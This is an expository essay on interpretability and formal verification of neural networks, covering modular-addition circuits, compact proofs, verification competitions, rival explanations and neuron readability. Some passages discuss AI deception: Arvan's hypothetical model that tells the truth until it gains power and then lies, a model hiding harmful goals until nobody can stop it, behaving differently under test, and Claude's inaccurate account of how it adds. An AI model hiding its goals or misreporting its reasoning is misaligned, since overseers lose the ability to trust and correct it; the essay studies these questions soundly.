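A Pizza network takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 7 and 9 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on one line through the centre. So the network can compute the sum from the line the midpoint lies on, or from the pair of thin slices around that line, which give the network its name.

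The further apart the two numbers are, the closer their midpoint is to the centre, and the harder it is to tell which line it is on. 1 and 7 are exactly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. In the formula for the scores, this weakness appears as an extra factor:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

For 3 + 5 modulo 7, the factor is 0.62, so the right answer still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. For 1 + 4, the factor is only 0.22.

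The formula for how a Pizza network adds predicts errors that we couldn't predict from knowing only that the network adds. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to a single circle, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and its accuracy on pairs of numbers at certain distances from each other fell to zero, as the formula implies. With three circles it got 91.4 percent right, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. A Clock network with three circles got everything right. The Pizza formula also accounted for 99 percent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores on a single circle, compared with only 75 percent for the Clock formula.

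Small changes to a network's width, or to how much it uses attention, can switch it from one method to the other. Some networks run several imperfect versions of the Pizza method side by side, and others do something more complicated. So someone who has worked out one network can't assume that another trained on the same task works the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the methods are nevertheless the same at a more abstract level: each circle narrows down the answer, and the network combines these partial answers, much as one can recover a number from its remainders after several divisions. Both descriptions can be true, but we need the more detailed one to predict which pairs of numbers will cause trouble. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found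 the trigonometry outside language-style networks too, in an image generator that had learned to add numbers given as pictures.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime do so by adding exponents, the way one adds hours on a clock. Modulo 7, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 2 is 3^2, 6 is 3^3 and 5 is 3^5. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 5, and 3^5 is 5, which is correct because 12 leaves remainder 5. Researchers had been using the wrong tool, so the weights seemed to use every frequency at once and the method looked too messy to describe. Once they sorted the numbers by exponent instead of by size, only a few frequencies remained. A network can therefore look unreadable merely because nobody has yet found the right way to arrange its weights, though this doesn't prove that every network has such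 an arrangement.

### From an explanation to a proof

An explanation that passes many tests may still fail on untested inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used explanations to prove guarantees that cover every input. They trained 151 small transformers on the even simpler task of outputting the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

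These networks give more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the integer just below it. Given 5, 20, 10 and 21, a network puts roughly 77 percent of its attention on 21 and almost all the rest on 20, so it outputs 21.

The network's input is a list of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, so there are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs. The simplest way to prove the network's accuracy is to run it on every input and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy without any understanding of how the network works, but each number added to the list multiplies the work by 64. With ten numbers, there would be about 10^18 inputs.

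A shorter proof uses the structure of the network. Attention produces a weighted average of the contributions of the numbers on the list. If the right answer scores highest whenever the list contains only the largest number, the last number and copies of one other, it also scores highest for mixtures, because averaging scores that all put the right answer first keeps it first. The proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers, and there are roughly 64^3 combinations of those, however long the lists are. A still shorter proof uses the finding that small numbers get very little attention, so it groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst case for them.

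| Proof | Approximate operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2^47 (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Check three different numbers at a time | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also lump small numbers together | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less work than the first and loses fewer than five percentage points. It establishes something about 17 million runs of the network without performing them, so it is a real shortcut. The third saves another factor of 16 but loses 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of constructing such proofs and found the same trade-off throughout, with shorter proofs guaranteeing less. Among proofs of similar length, those based on a more accurate explanation guaranteed more. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore recommends such proofs as a test of explanations, since a vague or mistaken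 explanation will yield a long proof or a weak bound.

The losses come from the parts of the network that the explanation leaves out. In the table that sets how much attention each number gets, one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, so a proof might keep that pattern and treat everything else as a small error. But the table is a product of several weight matrices, each with small errors of its own, and the proof has to allow for the worst way in which they could combine. If 100 errors of 0.01 each have random signs, they mostly cancel and add up to about 0.1, but unless someone can show that they cancel, the proof must assume a total of 1. If each of ten layers then doubled the possible error, the total would be about 1,000, and the guarantee would be worthless. Gross and colleagues found that the worst case for their networks was orders of magnitude larger than the actual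 error, even with a single layer. Multiplying the matrices out would show how the errors really combine, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that work.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel. If so, this obstacle does come from the logic having been learned, since a programmer writing a function to find the largest of four numbers wouldn't scatter thousands of small meaningless values through it. They suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about what the errors typically do, which would lack the certainty of a proof.

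Later work has extended the method but has not removed the obstacle. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) credits Wu and colleagues with showing, for networks that learn more general mathematical operations, that a more detailed explanation yields a stronger guarantee for a proof of the same length. Somebody had to write each of these proofs by hand, so the paper proposes a way to build them automatically. It uses a *crosscoder*, a second network trained to redescribe the activity of many layers of the first as a limited set of features, and builds the proof from that description. In tests on a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple children's stories, this gave meaningful bounds for single layers, but the errors for the whole model were so large that the bound guaranteed nothing.

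### Proofs that need no explanation

Engineers can also prove things about a network that nobody understands. Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two ReLU units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. We can't try every value of x, because there are infinitely many. We can instead use *interval bounds*, which means calculating the range of each unit's output from the range of x. As x goes from −1 to 1, both units' outputs stay between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. That bound is correct but too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The calculation doesn't account for the first unit reaching 1 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is −1.

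*Branch-and-bound* deals with this by cutting the range into pieces. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit is always 0, so y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit is always 0, and y is again at most 1. The two pieces cover every possible input, so the proof is complete. If either piece had been inconclusive, we would have cut it again. Meanwhile, the software searches for a counterexample, since a single input that breaks the rule disproves it.

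The best tools bound each neuron's output with straight lines instead of intervals. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to exactly 1, so the network's output, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), never exceeds 1, and the proof doesn't need to split the input range. None of these proofs uses the fact that the network computes the absolute value of x.

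The number of pieces makes the problem hard, because it can double with each unit that might be on or off. This doubling is how the problem's NP-completeness shows up in practice. A network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 on-off combinations, though a good tool rules out most of them in large groups.

The 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 units, advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". In 2017, Katz and colleagues introduced a verification tool and listed ten properties that the networks ought to have. One is that a network must not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each,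 which makes 186 verification problems. In the early work, a problem could take anything from seconds to days, and some never finished. The current competition for such tools allows 116 seconds per problem.

### What the tools can verify

That competition is VNN-COMP, which has taken place every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. It competed against twelve other tools in 2026, and had also won against six in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems. Two researchers at Stony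 Brook University had used an AI coding agent to write it in two months.

The 94 percent success rate doesn't apply to networks in general, because participants propose many of the problems and vote on which ones count. One set includes cases that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to finish in 1,000 seconds, and for several of its own sets, the α,β-CROWN team left out the cases that a basic method could already prove. Even so, a deliberately simple entry solved 1,551 of the 3,373 problems. The tools can also be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect or unsupported result for α,β-CROWN, 94 for the tool in fourth place and none for Vibecheck. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so the verdict on a case extremely close to the limit can depend on how the computer did the arithmetic.

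Most of the networks have between a few thousand and a few million weights. The largest, an image classifier, has 138 million. Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because some of the problems for that network let only one pixel change, which leaves very few inputs to cover. The usual property for image networks is *robustness*, which means that the network must give a photograph the same label even if any or all of its pixels become slightly lighter or darker. This guarantee covers only small changes to that photograph, so it doesn't extend to a new photograph of the same object.

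Robustness is hard to prove even for networks trained to make the proof easier. One such network classified 85 percent of its test images correctly. The verification program α,β-CROWN proved that 60 percent of the images would keep their correct label under any change of up to 2 steps per pixel on a scale of 255. For another 14 percent, it had neither proved nor disproved this after 1,000 seconds.

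A large language model has thousands of times as many weights as most of these networks, and for now researchers apply the tools to language models one layer at a time. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff examined the stand-in networks that people use to read features from a language model. They used verification software to calculate a limit on how far a stand-in could stray from the layer it stands for when words in a sentence were replaced by synonyms. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, this limit was modest in the first layers but so large in later ones that the researchers doubted whether the features there still meant anything. Training the stand-in for one layer with verification in mind reduced the limit by about 90 percent. For image networks, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a way to find circuits that provably agree with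 the full network over a whole region of inputs.

### Properties that nobody can write down

Even apart from network size, specifying what to verify can be difficult. A verification tool needs two formulas, one for the set of inputs and one for the condition that the output must satisfy. Both are easy to state for ACAS Xu because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, and its output is one of five instructions. Gross and colleagues likewise point out that their method can cover any aspect of a network's performance for which there is a formal specification.

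The competition's one set of language problems shows how much changes when the input is text. Some of the sentences ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, a question EU law requires chatbots to answer truthfully. Software rewrites each sentence in several ways, and a language model turns every version into a list of 30 numbers. The set of inputs is the smallest box that contains all these lists. The tool must then prove that a small network, with about 4,000 weights, classifies every point in the box as asking whether the chatbot is a robot.

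A successful proof covers the infinitely many points in the box. But a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box, and some points inside may not correspond to any sentence. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, which is far larger than the network it feeds.

"Harmless" is harder still, because the same text can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. The maximum dose of a painkiller is useful to a nurse but dangerous to someone considering an overdose. One could train a second network to label answers as harmful or harmless, then prove that the chatbot never produces an answer labelled harmful. But the guarantee would be only as good as the labels, which depend on the second network's own learned logic.

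Someone who wrote a chatbot entirely by hand would have the same problem, because knowing what every line does would not give them a formula that defines harm. They could still prove narrower properties that a formula can express, such as that the program never sends a payment above a certain limit. Developers can often get the same guarantee with a trained network by enforcing the limit in the payment software, so that the proof doesn't have to cover the network.

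## Can several accounts of the same network fit the evidence equally well?

When nobody can write a property down as a formula, people usually have to test for it, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody tries. Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, argued in the journal AI & Society in 2024 that this makes it impossible to know what a language model has learned. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan compares two rules that a model might follow. Under the honest rule, it tells humans the truth. Under the time-limited rule, it tells them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lies. Until that moment both rules produce the same behaviour, so no earlier test can distinguish them. (The date has passed, but one can always substitute a later one.)

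There are endlessly many time-limited rules, one for every date or condition that has not yet occurred. Arvan concludes that testing can never show a model to be safe. He concludes the same about mechanistic interpretability, because researchers can observe a model's internal activity in only a small share of the situations that might arise. He also concludes that a model is always far more likely to have learned a harmful rule than a harmless one, because many more harmful rules fit the evidence.

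### Grue and quus

Arvan's argument draws on two older puzzles, one of which the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in the 1950s. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. The evidence fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green", but if the first is true, emeralds first examined after the date will be blue.

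Goodman answered the objection that "green" is simpler by arguing that simplicity depends on one's language, as Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). Suppose people grew up with the words "grue" and "bleen", which is "grue" with the colours swapped. To say that emeralds are green, they would have to say that emeralds are grue before the date and bleen afterwards, which would sound as contrived to them as "grue" does to us.

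In 1982, Saul Kripke posed a puzzle about arithmetic, which *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies to language models. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. By "plus" they may always have meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. 68 plus 57 is 125 and 68 quus 57 is 5, but none of the person's past sums shows which one they meant. Kripke took the problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that "no course of action could be determined by a rule" (quoted in *Machines of Meaning*, 2024). According to *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026), Kripke read Wittgenstein as answering that meaning depends on a community whose members correct one another.

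We can build a similar case from the temperature converter, which multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. A capped converter has one extra ReLU unit:

output = 1.8 × input + 32 − 1.8 × ReLU(input − 100)

| Input (°C) | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain converter (°F) | 32 | 122 | 212 | 302 |
| Capped converter (°F) | 32 | 122 | 212 | 212 |

Someone who tests only temperatures from 0 to 100 will never find a difference. Replacing the 100 with any higher number gives another converter that passes all the same tests.

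### What the weights settle

Anyone who can see the capped converter's weights will notice the 100 and know where its behaviour changes. They can also run it on 150. Goodman's emeralds are different, because nobody can yet examine the ones that people will dig up next century.

A language model's weights likewise fix its next-token probabilities for every input, including inputs that mention a future date. A bare model has no clock and gets the date from its input, where a tester can write any date. If a model accepts only inputs of limited length, the number of possible prompts is finite, although Arvan writes that users could give ChatGPT an uncountably large number. So there is a fact about which function the network computes, and its developers have all the information that determines it.

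Kripke's sceptic would not be satisfied because, as Kripke observed, a machine can break down, and whether an output counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended. But that question is about what the machine ought to do, so someone who wants to predict what it will do, faults included, doesn't need to answer it.

Someone could have all of a network's weights and still not know which short description of it to trust on inputs that nobody has run. For example, nobody can check the description "it tells the truth" by reading the 1.75 trillion weights that Arvan attributes to ChatGPT. Testers also cannot easily reproduce the inputs that an agent would receive if it controlled a country's power grid. Arvan is right that tests alone cannot guarantee that a description will hold in such conditions.

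There is other evidence besides tests, however. In 1994 Intel spent $475 million recalling its Pentium chip, which divided most pairs of numbers correctly but got a few slightly wrong because some entries were missing from a table. This was a real case of something like quus in logic designed by people. Nobody can test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so by Arvan's reasoning nobody could know that a chip divides correctly. A commenter in *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible*, a LessWrong forum discussion, points out that Intel turned to formal verification and avoided another major recall of that kind for the next 30 years. Intel's engineers had two advantages, though. They could state exactly what correct division is, and they knew what each part of the chip was for.

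### Ordinary induction, or something worse?

Arvan's reasoning applies to gravity too. Every observation of falling objects so far fits the theory that gravity will stop in 2030, the theory that it will stop in 2031, and so on. The person who started the LessWrong discussion accepts this, but thinks people can trust the simplest explanation of nature but not of a language model, because training can have complicated effects that nobody intended.

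The number of harmful rules that fit the evidence doesn't make it probable that a network learned one of them. By the same reasoning, gravity would be almost certain to end, because many rules under which it ends also fit the evidence. The inference works only if all the rules that fit are equally likely, and training doesn't make them so. For the network that learned to add modulo 113, training left out about 8,900 questions. There are about 113^8,900 ways to answer them, all consistent with the training data. A rule picked at random from these would get about one in 113 of the left-out questions right, but the network got nearly all of them right.

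Something must have favoured addition. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls this an *inductive bias*, meaning the assumptions a learner uses to get from data it has seen to data it hasn't, since logic alone doesn't connect the two. The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that every learner needs such a bias, because all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every way the unseen data could turn out.

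Networks are harder to predict than emeralds because their inductive bias may differ from that of the people studying them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that people find green things alike because noticing them was useful to our ancestors. Image networks have no such history, and they pick up patterns in photographs that mean nothing to people. This helps explain why a change too small for a person to see can make a network label a photograph differently. A programmer would be unlikely to write a rule that depends on such patterns, so it matters here that the logic was learned. But this is a reason to distrust only some generalisations, not all of them.

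*The Problem Of Grue Isn't* (Briggs, 2015) argues that the riddle goes away once we think about causes. Nothing about an emerald would make the next one blue after the date, but autumn leaves do turn from green to red, and somebody who knows why can predict it. So for a language model, we should ask whether anything would cause its behaviour to change. One possible cause, Arvan suggests, is that a model with harmful goals would do best to hide them until nobody could stop it. Researchers can investigate whether models behave differently when they recognise a test, and the number of imaginable rules does not affect the answer.

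Arvan's own remedy also relies on induction. He thinks people can control AI only as they control other people, through police, armies and social pressure. But an AI that gives in to such pressure today might be following the rule "give in until 2030". If evidence about past behaviour were worthless, we could not use it to show that deterrence works either.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

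Looking inside a network should reduce the number of possible accounts of it, but often many remain. Consider a network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise:

A = ReLU(3x − y)

B = ReLU(3y − x)

output = (ReLU(A − B) + ReLU(B − A)) / 3

| x | y | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

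To explain unit A as a logic gate, we have to decide which of its values count as "true". In the relay reading, every value above 1 counts. A is then true whenever x is 1, so it only passes x along, and a later layer compares it with y. In the early-comparison reading, only values above 2.5 count. A then means "x and not y", so the first layer has already made the comparison. If we treat B the same way, both readings fit every row of the table.

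An experiment called an *interchange intervention* can help to decide between them. The experimenter runs the network on (0, 0) but replaces A's value with 2, the value it has on (1, 1). On the relay reading, this amounts to changing x to 1, so the output should become 1. On the early-comparison reading, A is still false, so the output should stay at 0. The output is 2/3, which is closer to 1 than to 0 and so favours the relay reading.

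In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for all such explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly. They used two standard strategies from mechanistic interpretability.

In the circuit-first strategy, they tested every part of the network that connects the inputs to the output, and found 85 parts, or circuits, that could compute XOR without the rest. They then listed every consistent way to read each circuit's units as logic gates. This gave an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

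In the algorithm-first strategy, the researchers chose two ways of building XOR out of simpler gates, then looked for groups of units that behaved like those gates under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even this causal test did not settle which algorithm the network used or which units carried it out.

Méloux and colleagues trained many networks on various logic gates and found more explanations in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm-first one. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation. The circuit-first figures are too low because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. Training a network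 on several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

Here a single network with known weights supports many explanations, whereas in the modular addition case separately trained networks learned different methods. The problem can arise even without training, as in the small XOR network above, whose weights were chosen by hand.

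### Do rival explanations predict different things?

All 45,500 explanations of the XOR network give the same output for each of its four possible inputs, so having so many is not a problem for someone who only wants to predict the output. Méloux and colleagues raise the possibility that explanations need only be useful for predicting and controlling a network. They compare this to classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in Lagrange's way or Hamilton's with the same experimental predictions.

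Evidence from larger networks supports this reply. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D ... A B C". The researchers extracted 75 circuits, using groups of common words for some and groups of rarer words for others. The circuits contained different connections, but connections found with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the word groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The extraction method had apparently picked different parts of the network that could do the same job.

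*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found much less agreement. It examined how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Mahale varied the settings of the circuit-finding software, using only settings from published work, and 7,561 combinations produced a usable circuit. A typical pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections, and the circuits also differed in what they did. In about 48 percent of them the behaviour was mainly in the early layers, and in 44 percent it was mainly in the late ones. Two auditors using the same software on the same model could therefore reach opposite conclusions about where the behaviour occurs.

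The two studies may differ partly because their circuits had to reproduce different amounts of the behaviour. Makou and colleagues used one extraction method, tuned to keep the circuits close to the full model's output, while a third of Mahale's circuits kept only 10 of GPT-2's 32,491 connections. Mahale's circuits carried some information, since circuits of equal size contradicted each other less often than random ones did (27 percent of pairs, compared with 42 percent). But Mahale's study covers a single model and task, and there is no particular reason to expect circuits that barely reproduce a behaviour to agree about it.

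Rival explanations can also matter to someone who wants to change a network. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked small language models two-step questions, such as one about The Lion King that requires thinking of Simba first to reach the answer, Scar. Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", could change the answer to Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. The whole group changed the model's preferred answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. An engineer who found one such subset and protected it from interference could not rely on the answer staying the same, because interference with the other subset could still change it.

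Stricter causal tests can rule out some explanations, as the interchange intervention did for the small XOR network. But these tests require translating the network's activity into the explanation's terms, for example by choosing 1 or 2.5 as the cut-off for "true". In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complicated. They also found translations that perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, which those models cannot do. Researchers therefore have to limit the translations they allow, for instance to weighted sums. This is Goodman's problem again, because they must decide in advance which descriptions count as natural.

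*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends also running every method on a randomised network, to check whether the method finds an explanation where there is nothing to explain. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon appeared to show it responding to photographs of people.) The paper also recommends judging an explanation by the questions people can answer correctly with it, including questions about situations not used to construct it.

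Explanations that fit a network on familiar data do sometimes fail on unfamiliar data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) describes simplified versions of language models, made for example by keeping only the strongest patterns in a part of the computation. These behaved much like the originals on familiar kinds of data, but matched them less well, and often performed worse, on unfamiliar data such as programming languages absent from the training data. Anyone relying on the simplified version would have predicted mistakes that the real model didn't make. The opposite error would be more dangerous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that a model may have a circuit for deception even if researchers find none in a simplified stand-in.

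## How much of a large language model's logic can be read, and does that help to predict it?

Researchers often study large language models through simplified stand-ins because the models' own parts have long seemed unreadable. In a handwritten program, a variable usually stands for one thing. The nearest equivalent in a network is a unit, or *neuron*, but a single neuron may become active for things that seem unrelated. A famous neuron in an image classifier responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

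### More features than neurons

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network may need to keep track of more features than it has neurons, so it represents each feature by a combination of values across many neurons. Suppose that a layer has only two neurons but needs three features:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Computer code | −0.5 | −0.87 |

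To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the feature's two numbers, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. French prose gives the neurons the values 1 and 0, so the reading is 1 for French and zero for poetry and code. In a French poem, the values for French and poetry add up to 0.5 and 0.87. The readings are then 0.5 for French, 0.5 for poetry and zero for code, which identifies the right features but at half strength. If all three features occur together, their values cancel out and every reading is zero. The scheme works because most features are absent from most texts. But neuron 1 is hard to interpret by itself, since −0.5 could mean either poetry or code.

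A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network meant to separate the features again. It takes in a layer's activity, passes it through many more units than the layer has, and rebuilds the activity from them. It is trained to rebuild the activity accurately while keeping nearly all of its units at zero. In the example above, an autoencoder with three units could do this by using one for each feature. Researchers then label each unit by looking at the texts that make it active.

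In 2024 researchers at Anthropic extracted up to 34 million features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in this way. One was for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they held its activity at a high value, the model brought the bridge into its answers to unrelated questions. So the feature's label correctly predicted the effect of changing its activity.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with *attribution graphs*. They trained a stand-in with 30 million features to reproduce what the model's layers of neurons do. For one prompt at a time, they recorded which features were active and calculated how much each contributed to later features and to the answer. They then dropped the weak links and grouped similar features, which left a diagram a person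 could follow. To test the diagram, they suppressed some features in the real model and checked whether its output changed as expected.

In one prompt, the model had to add 36 and 59. The graph showed two parallel paths. The first added the numbers roughly, as something near 36 plus something near 60. The second used only the last digits, applying a rule that was in effect memorised, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95.

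When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, the output described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and so on. The people who wrote its training texts presumably explain addition this way, but the graph shows a different method. Forgetting to carry gives 85, whereas a rough estimate that is too low or too high could give 85 or 105. Anyone who relied on the model's description would expect only the carrying mistake.

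The graph also helped explain behaviour that doesn't look like arithmetic. The features for 6 + 9 became active when the model filled in the year in a reference to a scientific journal, because calculating that year meant adding the volume number to the year before the journal began.

Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even these successes covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Each attribution graph also explains only one prompt. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that moving from such graphs to a general account of the model requires solving a problem that superposition causes in the weights.

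### Large connections that do nothing

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, demonstrated the problem in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". But when they calculated how strongly "IN" directly promotes each possible next token, the strongest connection was to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Someone who relied on the largest weight to predict the model's output would therefore be wrong.

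The connection is a side effect of representing many features in few dimensions. When training strengthens a link to one feature, it also changes the links to others that share the same neurons. In the example with three features, raising the reading for French also lowers the readings for poetry and code. Other parts of the model usually outweigh the unwanted links, so training exerts little pressure to remove them. These links are a product of training, like the stray values that weaken proofs about small networks.

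One way to deal with these links is to measure how much each one affects the output and delete those that matter least. Turner and colleagues first listed every direct link between the model's tokens, positions and features separately, which turned 2.9 million weights into 331 million links. Deleting the least effective 70 percent barely affected the model's predictions, but roughly half of the links they sampled helped the predictions at least slightly. Preserving 90 percent of the total help would require keeping about 2.4 percent of the links, or eight million, which is nearly three times the number of weights in the model. The researchers suspect that a better set of features would allow a shorter description, but they haven't found such a set.

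### Are the neurons readable after all?

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that researchers had given up on neurons too early. Cammarata had helped find the original example of superposition, in which an image network appeared to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks the team misinterpreted it, because no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons.

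A neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B can take positive or negative values, and Cammarata counts each side, or *pole*, separately. The essay estimates from preliminary audits that about 90 percent of the poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

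Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activity and what one counts as a single job. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" during training and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". That could count as one job or two, though the connection makes sense either way. The unexplained 2 to 4 percent also amounts to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, because Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles.

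Shone and Dunlap (2026) provide some independent support for this idea in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them active. One neuron becomes active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

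A correct description of a neuron should also predict when the neuron will be active. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested this on a larger Qwen model, using AI agents to write the descriptions. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy. For example, one neuron responds to mentions of Colorado, which most random passages don't contain. In a harder test, the second model predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. The researchers then replaced the neuron's actual activity with these predictions, which restored 73 percent of the recoverable performance.

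They also found that the model relied on few neurons at a time. When they kept only the most active 7.8 percent of the neurons in the parts they tested, the loss rose by 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 models, allowing the same rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. The largest model has 62 layers of 21,504 neurons, so it needs nearly 290,000 of them for each token. A person could read the description of any one of these neurons, but could not read all the descriptions needed for every word of an answer.

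Cammarata and the interference researchers therefore disagree less than the essay's title suggests. A neuron can have a clear function even when many of its connections to other neurons do nothing useful. Predicting a network from its parts requires knowing what each part does and how the parts combine, and so far the evidence for readable neurons is much better than the evidence for readable connections.

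### Aiming for less than a full account

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that a full account of a large network is the wrong goal, because such networks are complex systems that people may never be able to reduce to an explanation short enough to grasp. They recommended starting with coarse-grained patterns in a network's activity. They may be right that a complete explanation is out of reach, but a network would still be far more predictable if people could read whichever part they needed. Engineers work this way with operating systems, though nobody knows every line of one.

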